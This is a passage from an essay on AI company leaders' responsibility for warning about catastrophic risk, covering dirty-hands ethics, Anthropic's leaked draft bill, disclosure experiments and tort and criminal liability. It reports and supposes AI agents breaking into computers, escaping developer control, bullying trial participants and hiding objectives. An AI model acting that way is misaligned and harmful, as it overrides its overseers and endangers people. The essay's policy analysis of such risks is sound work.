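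The comparison with Enron is harsh, since Anthropic has at least asked for a law requiring evaluators. But Karpf is right that a company has not really submitted to outside judgment if it can withdraw its consent whenever the judgment is inconvenient.

### Oppenheimer and the uses of anguish

AI leaders often invite comparison with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman was annoyed, and later called him a "cry-baby scientist". In a 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin".

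Some of his colleagues disliked this. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, is said to have remarked that people sometimes confess to a sin to take credit for it. This resembles the complaint that AI leaders' warnings advertise the power of their products.

Oppenheimer never quite disowned the bomb. On a visit to Japan in 1960 he spoke of his anguish about his part in its history, but did not say he regretted his responsibility for its technical success. This is close to what Walzer would expect of someone with dirty hands, who thinks he did wrong but might do it again.

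His actions give his remarks more weight. In 1946 he helped write a plan to put atomic energy under international control. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. His opposition to that weapon was among the charges against him when the government took away his security clearance in 1954.

Oppenheimer differs from the heads of AI companies in two important ways. He built the bomb for an elected government during a war, so he had a better claim to be acting for the public. But he expressed his guilt after the bombs had fallen and he had left Los Alamos, whereas AI leaders are speaking while they can still change what they build.

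Public anguish can also make it easier to carry on. Walzer distrusted the "suffering servant" who sends people to their deaths and tells everyone how much it pains him. He wrote that we suspect such people of masochism or hypocrisy, and that "while we are often wrong, we are not always wrong."

Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, takes the suspicion further by arguing that the theory of dirty hands is seductive because it presents leaders as martyrs who ruin themselves for everyone else. Leaders often claim that a terrible act is necessary when it isn't, and the hope of glory makes them poor judges of their own case. A responsible leader who knew this history would therefore be very reluctant to believe that the act was necessary this time. Hall is writing about politicians and violence, but his argument seems at least as strong for executives, who may hope for a fortune as well as glory.

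Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, doubts that suffering matters much. He points to Hoederer, the Communist leader in Sartre's play, who calmly says his hands are dirty up to the elbows. Tillyris thinks a good politician can acknowledge the wrong in an act without being tormented by it, and he questions a culture that expects leaders to display contrition.

Tillyris is right that a calm leader may be no worse than an anguished one. An executive who never expresses anguish but gives regulators the power to stop a training run has done more for the people at risk than one who speaks movingly about it in interviews but keeps that power. Anguish still has value, though, if Williams is right that leaders who hate what they are doing are more likely to stop when it is no longer necessary.

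The public can compare what an executive says with what he does, even though it cannot see how he feels. Oppenheimer's listeners could compare his talk of sin with his advice against the hydrogen bomb. Amodei and Altman will face a similar test if Congress takes up a bill that would slow their companies more than their rivals.

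## Whether warning the public shifts responsibility

When Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations in September 2026, they told governments what could go wrong and asked them to set safeguards. A leader who has done that might say that governments now share responsibility for the danger, because they know about it and have more power than any company to stop it.

### A notice on the car

Suppose the driver with bad brakes puts a large notice on the car saying so. A friend who was about to get in can read it and decide to walk. If he gets in anyway, he bears some responsibility for what happens to him. A pedestrian who sees the notice in time may be able to jump out of the way. But the notice doesn't protect a toddler on the crossing, and the driver is no less to blame for hitting the toddler than if she had kept quiet.

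Some warnings about AI help people protect themselves. For example, someone who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes can check its answers. But nobody can use a warning about superintelligence to protect themselves from it.

Warning people about a danger is a poor substitute for removing it. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design should generally do so instead of leaving a significant danger in place and warning people about it. People miss or forget warnings, but a guard on a saw protects them even when they aren't thinking about it. By the same reasoning, a company that has a practical way to cut off internet access during training can't excuse leaving it on by warning that its models might escape.

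A warning does much more good when the people who hear it can act. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam and warns the town below has done nearly all she can, provided she didn't build the dam and cannot drain the reservoir. Jacob Coxon was in roughly that position after he resigned. The head of a frontier AI company is more like the dam's owner, who urges the town to regulate dams while continuing to fill the reservoir.

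### Blame does not have to add up to 100 percent

Governments can take on more blame without companies having any less. Talk of shifting responsibility suggests a fixed amount to be divided between them, which is roughly how compensation works, because a victim needs to be paid only once.

Suppose a factory owner stores explosives next to a school and writes to the safety inspector about it, but the inspector ignores the letter. If the explosives go off, the inspector deserves much more blame than he would have without the letter, but the owner deserves just as much as before. If sending a warning reduced the owner's blame, he could escape almost all of it by writing to a thousand inspectors.

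The owner would have a better defence if the inspector had examined the explosives and told him they were safe, because he would then have had a reason to believe it. Sending a letter would not by itself have given him that reason. No regulator has told an AI company that it is safe to build a superintelligence.

A warning can also make the people who hear it more blameworthy if they do nothing. An official who believes the warning and has the power to act, but fails to do so without good reason, is reckless rather than negligent. Warnings from AI leaders could therefore make some politicians reckless without making the leaders any less reckless.

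### What governments owe

Stuart Russell told AFP in February that governments' letting private companies play Russian roulette with humanity was "a total dereliction of duty", as quoted by Fortune. According to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he thinks the onus is on world leaders because they can act collectively. This is a good reason to blame governments in particular for the lack of common rules, which no company could impose on its rivals, but their failure to act does not make the companies any less guilty of endangering people.

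Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing harm that could be serious and irreversible. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and covers threats to humanity's existence. They combine it with the right to life, which they say requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

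The most doubtful step is treating a principle usually applied to the environment as a general rule that binds every state. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content, and the United States has long resisted treating it as binding. The American government has also maintained that its obligations under the main treaty protecting the right to life stop at its borders, which would exclude Ms Smith, the farmer in Malawi. A duty to take precautions also does not specify which ones, so a government could claim to have met it with anything from a reporting rule to a ban.

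Even if the argument succeeds, it gives the companies no defence, since a state's duty to prevent a danger to life arises from somebody creating that danger.

### The case for leaving it to elected governments

A defender of the companies could reply that in a democracy, elected bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, just as they, and not car makers, set speed limits. A legislature can hear from cancer patients who might benefit from AI as well as from people who fear extinction. An executive who imposes his own view, even a cautious one, is deciding for people who never chose him. On this view, a company that discloses everything it knows and obeys the law has met its responsibility.

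The defence that warning the public shifts responsibility should appeal to critics such as Coxon, who said that private companies should not be making the decision alone. It also works well for a drug company that reports every side effect to the regulator and sells only what the regulator approves.

The argument that a public warning shifts responsibility to lawmakers is much weaker when they have not yet decided, because the company then has no public judgment to follow. Waiting also shows more respect for elected government than going ahead, because it leaves lawmakers more to decide later. If a company is too cautious, Congress can still fund a faster programme or encourage a rival, although some patients may die in the meantime. Congress could not correct a decision to go ahead that caused human extinction.

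The defence also assumes that the people who received the warning had the time, power and information to act on it.

### Whether anyone could act in time

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared American political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. In September he was worried about what swarms of AI agents might do within 6 to 12 months.

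If he is right, members of Congress could believe the warning, work at their normal speed and still act too late. Someone who thinks this cannot regard telling Congress as enough. The companies also partly control how long Congress has, since training new models faster leaves it less time.

Amodei writes that he did not ask for strong laws earlier because in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day threaten millions of people, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argues that laws written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported *transparency* laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. It helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois.

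This is a good reason not to write detailed rules too early, but a weaker reason not to set up a regulator. Congress could have created an agency in 2024 and let it write the rules as the dangers became clearer. Amodei could answer that hardly anyone in Washington was willing to do even that. He says most policymakers then saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and that transparency felt like all that was possible.

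### A president who calls it a hoax

The American government has the power to act. By September it had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). But on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Donald Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about efforts to limit it.

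Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Leaders who do so might be sincere, or they might expect the rules to hurt their rivals more.

If Trump really believes that the danger is a hoax, he is at most negligent, like Mark Zuckerberg or Jensen Huang. But he has less excuse than most people for not looking into it. ABC News reported that a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates some of the companies' models.

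His refusal, however, means that the companies have to be more careful. Suppose the driver with bad brakes asks a friend to stand at the crossing and hold people back, and he refuses. She can blame him for refusing, but she now knows that nobody is guarding the crossing, so she has to drive more carefully than if he had agreed. After 14 September, AI leaders knew that they could not rely on the president to catch their mistakes.

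Altman seemed to accept something like this. He had written that weekend that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", although he thought companies would need the government's help with international coordination. By that standard, neither competition from a rival in San Francisco nor a president's refusal to regulate would excuse OpenAI for going too fast.

Ordinary citizens also heard the warnings, but each could easily leave it to someone else to act. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

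American voters who believe the warnings probably ought to do something, such as asking candidates about AI. But each voter's duty is small, because one voter has very little power.

### A warning written for investors

People also need the right information to act on a warning. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, thinks Anthropic's prospectus gives it to the wrong people. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), he points out that the document presents catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents as things that might cost Anthropic money. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about how its products could harm everyone else.

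He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks and who has been harmed by them. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. He would want the statement to explain who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

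Chakravorti's complaint that the prospectus is about investors is a little unfair, since that is a prospectus's purpose. Anthropic also didn't cause any of his examples, and none is a catastrophe. But his main point is sound. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public's. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort more than results.

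A useful public statement about catastrophic risk would include the company's own estimate of the danger, what evidence would change that estimate, and how much the company thinks it adds to the danger. Ms Smith would learn far more from that than from a speech saying that AI could be a risk to humanity, though she still could not do much about the danger.

### What the companies asked lawmakers for

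A company has a better claim to have passed on some responsibility if it helped lawmakers act on its warning than if it got in their way. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI had opposed the bill, and Elon Musk had supported it. Anthropic had asked for changes that would have limited the state's power to act before a disaster, and after some amendments said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

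By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding federal rules modelled on those for aircraft. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

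On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds are similar to those in California's laws.

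Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would have to decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm that not blocking the model might cause.

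The requirement that a risk be imminent would be a serious obstacle. When Amodei expressed his worry about swarms of agents, the danger was about 6 to 12 months away, and a court might well decide that this was not imminent. The requirement also suits a sudden emergency better than a danger that builds up over a series of models.

The evaluators in the draft would register with the government but certify themselves, a weaker arrangement than Amodei himself had proposed in June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

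The draft would also have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic had helped to pass. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, does much the same, although it sets standards for evaluators and requires them to be licensed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought an early version of that bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make court orders against a dangerous model harder to get than they are now.

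Hashim thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic had a reason to want a court involved, because the Pentagon had tried to label it a security risk and the administration had banned one of its models. A president with the power to block dangerous models could use it to punish a company they dislike. But a law can guard against that by letting the company appeal quickly to a court after the government blocks a model, instead of making the government win in court first.

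Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language and had gone to a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. Cimino also said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei later said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

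That makes it less likely that Amodei was deliberately saying one thing in public and another in private, but it is a weak excuse. He had publicly warned that AI might take over the internet within a year, and a bill setting out when the government could stop a dangerous model was among the most important documents his company could send to Congress.

### Who should set the pace

A month before the leak, Karpf had argued that the AI industry should not regulate itself, however good its leaders' intentions. He wrote that Amodei had consistently called for regulation, but only regulation that gave Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests Anthropic already used. He expected Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) made the point more mildly, urging readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously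 but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

The leaked draft gives Karpf's suspicion some support, but a rule can help Anthropic and still be good. Any law that requires care favours companies that are already careful. A better test is whether a company supports rules stricter than the ones it already follows. The October draft mostly fails this test. Amodei's November proposal passes, because it would make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its research, and Anthropic had committed itself to only 14 days.

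Karpf is right that a company should not set the pace for everyone. But until a government does, each company has to choose its own speed, and going fast is as much a choice as going slowly. His argument supports regulation, but it doesn't justify a company continuing at full speed until regulation arrives.

### When advisers come clean

Giving a warning might also make a person behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with advisers who had a *conflict of interest*, meaning that their interests differed from those of the people they were advising.

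Students guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Other students advised them on the value, after examining the jars more closely and learning that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and only some of the students they advised learned of this incentive.

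Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when their interest was secret and $24 when it was disclosed. The people they advised guessed about $14, $17 and $18 on average, respectively. People discounted the advice more heavily when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore increased the advisers' earnings and reduced those of the people it was supposed to protect.

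Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why disclosure can backfire. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel *morally licensed* to give worse advice because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments and again found that disclosure could backfire. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) used coin jars to study advisers who had reputations to protect. It concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

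Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews experiments in which it reduced bias when people learned how good the advice had been, when they could punish bad advisers, or when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell that an adviser was lying. In real life, a biased adviser can usually say, often sincerely, that the advice seemed right at the time. The objection is plausible, although Cain is not a neutral judge because he helped run the original experiments.

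Leaders warn about AI catastrophe under conditions similar to those in which disclosure did harm. Nobody can check whether a leader's estimate of the danger was honest, and if the worst happens, nobody will be left to punish the leader for it. A chief executive who has told the world that AI might kill everyone could feel freer to keep building it because people have been warned.

But a student who overstates the value of a jar of coins to earn a few dollars is not much like an executive deciding whether to train a model. The advisers also disclosed a conflict of interest rather than a danger, and nobody has tested whether warning about AI makes its builders less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both took new precautions in the months when their leaders' warnings were loudest. Those precautions might have been stronger without the warnings, but they are not evidence that the warnings made the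 leaders careless.

The experiment applies more directly to companies that advise lawmakers on how to regulate them. Everyone in Congress knows that Anthropic has an interest in the rules for AI, but they may still rely too much on its suggestions. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone numbers, treated the result as a date, and then guessed when Attila the Hun had been defeated in Europe. Their guesses were drawn towards that date, although it was obviously irrelevant. A company's draft bill is a far more persuasive starting point than a phone number, and Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic's would similarly anchor the negotiations.

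In Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper, one thing that helped was showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side. Congress could do the same by commissioning a draft from people with no stake in an AI company and comparing it with a company's draft.

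## How admissions of risk could be used in court

A jury may later hear a warning that an executive gave to lawmakers or reporters. Suppose a clinic's office manager tells an AI agent to find the cheapest supplier of a drug. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers to see what the hospital pays, and corrupts some records in the process. A nurse relies on one of those records, and a patient dies from the wrong dose. The patient's family sues the agent's developer, whose chief executive once told an interviewer that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

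### Getting the interview before the jury

American courts usually exclude *hearsay*, which is a statement made outside court that a lawyer offers as proof that it is true. A party's own words are exempt when the other side uses them. Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a company's own words include statements by its authorised speakers and by its employees about matters within their jobs. Most states have similar rules.

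*§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, a guide to the rule, gives the example of a truck driver who says after a crash that he should not have been drinking. The jury can now hear such remarks in a lawsuit against the driver's employer, though many older decisions excluded them because nobody had authorised the driver to speak for the company.

Anything Amodei says about AI while running Anthropic could therefore be evidence against the company. Evan Hubinger's post about AI killing all humans probably could be too, because alignment is his job. Coxon's thread is harder to use, because the family would probably need him to testify if he had already left Anthropic when he posted it. Altman wrote his 2015 blog post before OpenAI existed, so he was not speaking as its employee. A lawyer could still offer the post to show that Altman had thought about the danger, rather than that the danger was real.

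These statements, which lawyers often call admissions, don't have to concede anything. *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* quotes a 2011 committee note under which a statement can qualify even if it was not against the speaker's interest. A warning that an executive gave only to impress investors would also qualify, although he could tell the jury that he hadn't meant it.

A judge can still exclude evidence that is much more likely to inflame a jury than to inform it. In a case about one hospital, a judge might exclude talk of human extinction for that reason.

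### What the interview would help to prove

The interview would be most useful for showing that the harm was *foreseeable*. People who carelessly cause harm generally aren't liable if nobody could have expected that kind of harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that companies' acknowledgments tend to support the conclusion that serious misuse of AI is foreseeable. They add that foreseeability is pliable, and that courts sometimes use it to spare defendants they think it would be unfair to hold liable.

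Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, makes a similar point about accidents in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He thinks Altman would struggle to claim that he didn't foresee harm from a misaligned system. But the details of such an accident will almost always be a surprise, so whether it counts as foreseeable depends on how generally the court describes it. After the summer of 2026, any developer could foresee an agent breaking into someone's computers, but few would have foreseen a search for cheap drugs ending in a wrong dose.

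The interview does not help prove that this developer's agent corrupted the hospital's records. An executive's estimate of the danger to the whole world cannot replace evidence missing from the hospital's computer logs. Proving that the agent was responsible could be difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved.

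The interview also doesn't show that the developer was negligent. Weil (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Liability* that when someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a lighter car would have been enough. He expects them to ask AI companies equally narrow questions about standard safety practices. The interview suggests that perhaps the company should not have built the agent at all, but courts are unlikely to consider that. The family would have a stronger case with an email in which an engineer asked for a filter that would have stopped the break-in and a manager refused.

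### From negligence to punitive damages

The family can recover the same compensation whether the developer was negligent or reckless, because their loss is the same. Recklessness matters mainly because it can lead to *punitive damages*, which a jury adds to punish the defendant and deter others. Courts generally allow these only for malice or recklessness, which Weil describes as conduct that even an ordinarily unreasonable person would have avoided.

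The interview is more valuable here, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The jury would still have to connect a remark about AI in general with the agent that killed the patient. If the chief executive had also read the engineer's email, the interview would help show that he understood how serious the warning was.

The Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the family won $5 million in compensation, they would probably receive at most $45 million in punitive damages, which is very little for a company worth $2 trillion.

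### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Nobody could collect damages for the catastrophe the executive had in mind. Even if AI killed only a million people and left survivors to sue, the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid all their claims. A company that cares only about money has no reason to prevent a disaster from getting worse once it is bad enough to bankrupt the company.

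Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for these risks when their systems cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. As an illustration, suppose a company does something that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is

$10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $10 million

but no court could ever collect it. Suppose the same conduct has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a near miss, such as an agent that tries to take over computers around the world but gets no further than one hospital. If courts award $1 billion in punitive damages whenever that happens, the company should expect to pay

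$1 billion ÷ 100 = $10 million

which equals the harm it risks.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks or bullies 100 people into taking a dangerous drug, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk would be $2 billion. Divided among the 100 patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages.

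This covers the whole risk only if a near miss was certain. If a near miss had a one in ten chance of happening, the company would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award should have been $20 billion. Weil's formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) can allow for this, provided juries use the smaller harms the company should have expected beforehand and not just those that happened.

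The awards quickly become too large to collect as the catastrophe becomes more likely.

| Chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Expected harm | Award needed if the chance of a near miss is one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| One in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| One in 100 | $100 billion | $10 trillion |

Weil told AXRP that he understood the largest insurance policies to be around $10 billion. The proposal therefore works only if near misses are far more common than catastrophes. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. An executive who thought the next model had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would be describing a danger too large for this method.

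The law would also have to change to allow these awards without proof of recklessness, as Weil wants. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make that change. A $2 billion award would also be 200 times the $10 million in compensation. The Supreme Court upheld an even higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it said juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A patient in the clinical trial could perhaps point to the risk that a catastrophe would have killed her, but probably not to the risk to 8 billion others. Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court by giving companies clear notice, though notice doesn't obviously answer the objection to punishing them for harm to strangers to the case.

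Existing law could also lead to an absurd result if AI caused human extinction. In almost every state, lawsuits over a death compensate relatives for what they lost and the dead person's estate for losses before death, but nobody for the lost life itself. Weil says that, taken literally, these rules would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, though he doubts courts would go that far.

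*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) makes the more practical objection that it may be hard to find small harms that reliably accompany the largest risks. Weil himself worries that companies might prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. An AI that had learned to hide its objectives, for example, might cause fewer small accidents yet be more dangerous. He therefore also wants companies to carry liability insurance, so that they have to convince a cautious insurer before deploying a system.

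Under Weil's proposal, an executive's warnings would no longer determine whether a company owed punitive damages. They could still affect the amount, because juries would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person with the company's information would have seen it. But a p(doom) of 10 percent would be a poor guide to that risk, since it is about AI as a whole. Jurors would learn much more from the company's tests of the failed system.

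### Endangerment without an injury

Reckless conduct can be a crime even if no one is hurt. Under section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code*, it is a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". For example, someone who fires a gun towards a crowd can be guilty even if every bullet misses.

In 2026 some people who fear AI argued that building it may already be a crime of this kind. They compared AI companies to a contractor who builds a bridge from poor materials, saying that both do shoddy work on something that could kill people if it fails. If a company's leader had said publicly that AI might kill people, that statement would be good evidence that the leader was aware of the risk.

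A prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the danger was real and the risk unjustified. The dangers of bullets and weak bridges are well understood, but experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Pennsylvania courts, applying a law with the same wording as the code, have required an actual present ability to inflict harm. A model still in training would be unlikely to meet that requirement, because it is dangerous mainly for what its successors might do.

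Courts have good reason to be cautious about letting juries convict people based on a disputed forecast, because juries could then convict vaccine researchers whose work frightened some experts. The offence also does not seem designed for dangers to all of humanity, since it is a misdemeanour, which carries at most a year in prison under the code.

Convicting technology companies is difficult even after people have died. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the flaw in the tank and left it unfixed to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but not the company.

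By contrast, a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. A leader who says that AI could kill everyone is a little like someone who says that large dogs can be dangerous. Anthropic's disclosures about break-ins by its own models are closer to the 30 incidents and would be much more useful to a prosecutor if a similar model later killed someone.

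### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues for an offence that does not depend on what anyone believed. About 700 AI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. A person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but the law does not recognise a guilty mind in an AI or treat it as an employee whose crimes its employer must answer for.

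Under Slabe's proposal, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that a company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Similarly, under a British law, a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

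In the hospital case, the developer would have to defend its safeguards, and a chief executive who had called the danger a fantasy would be no better off than one who had warned about it. Experts don't yet agree on what precautions are reasonable for frontier AI, so Slabe may be too optimistic in thinking that a responsible company would have little to worry about.

The offence also requires actual harm, so it would not apply to a company that took a grave risk but happened to cause no harm. A conviction would not show that anyone was reckless. Slabe describes the offence as essentially one of negligence, in which the company must prove that it took care.

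### The candour penalty

Suppose Dana and Eric run companies that sell equally dangerous AI agents. Dana's company tests its agent thoroughly, records 40 attempted break-ins, fixes what it can and publishes a warning. Eric calls the danger science fiction and runs no such tests. Each agent then kills a hospital patient, and each patient's family wins $5 million in compensation.

Dana's warning and test records help prove that she knew about the risk, so a jury might add $45 million in punitive damages. The family suing Eric may have no evidence that he knew about it. Dana could therefore pay ten times as much as Eric, although she was more careful and more honest. This is the *candour penalty*, the disadvantage people face when admitting a risk is used against them but staying silent is not.

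Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies will avoid investigating or documenting risks because the records could help prove negligence. Ramakrishnan, a co-author and law professor at Yale, has since argued that this is a fundamental flaw in using liability to govern frontier AI. Society depends heavily on the companies to discover what their models can do, so if they stop looking, everyone else stays ignorant too. He wants government agencies or neutral outside experts to have the power to investigate.

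A powerful objection to any rule that relies on what leaders have admitted is that it could discourage companies from testing for risks. Hiding alarming test results does harm, but a regulator can demand those results and an employee can leak them, which is impossible if the company never ran the tests.

Candour has already caused legal trouble. The subscribers who sued over an alleged agreement to slow down relied heavily on Amodei's September essay, and they would have had less to quote from a company head who had never called for a slower pace.

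Denying the danger carries legal risks too. Eric's private messages might show that he was worried, which would make his public denials look worse. If he avoided testing because he feared the results, a court might call him wilfully blind. But proving either would require evidence of what he privately thought, and a careful denier wouldn't put that in writing. The threat of investor lawsuits gives companies a stronger reason to be open, and may help explain why Anthropic's prospectus disclosed so much about its models.

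### Making honesty less costly

The most direct remedy is to make liability depend less on what executives believed. Negligence already does this to some extent, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have noticed. *Strict liability* goes further by making people pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were. It applies to activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

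The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harms. According to the institute's summary (2026), it would also stop developers from using contracts to make others cover their losses and allow class actions. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design covers smaller harms. It would make the developer pay if an AI did something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the AI intended or could have foreseen it.

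Under strict liability, Dana and Eric would each owe $5 million, and Dana's tests could save her money by finding faults before they killed anyone. *We should push for no fault liability* supports such a rule on the grounds that companies should never be worse off for gathering information. But if punitive damages still required recklessness, Dana's records could cost her the extra $45 million.

Strict liability could also discourage useful work. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI may benefit many people who never pay its developers, so a company that must pay for all the harm it causes but cannot charge for all the benefits might do too little of this work. Weil would rather subsidise those benefits than let companies impose risks on other people without paying for them.

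Another remedy is to require every company to disclose the same things. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI both announced the July break-in publicly and reported it to European regulators. According to an analysis that Slabe cites, new American state laws arguably did not require a report. A reporting rule alone would do little about Eric, who could honestly say he had found nothing, so the law would also have to make him run the tests.

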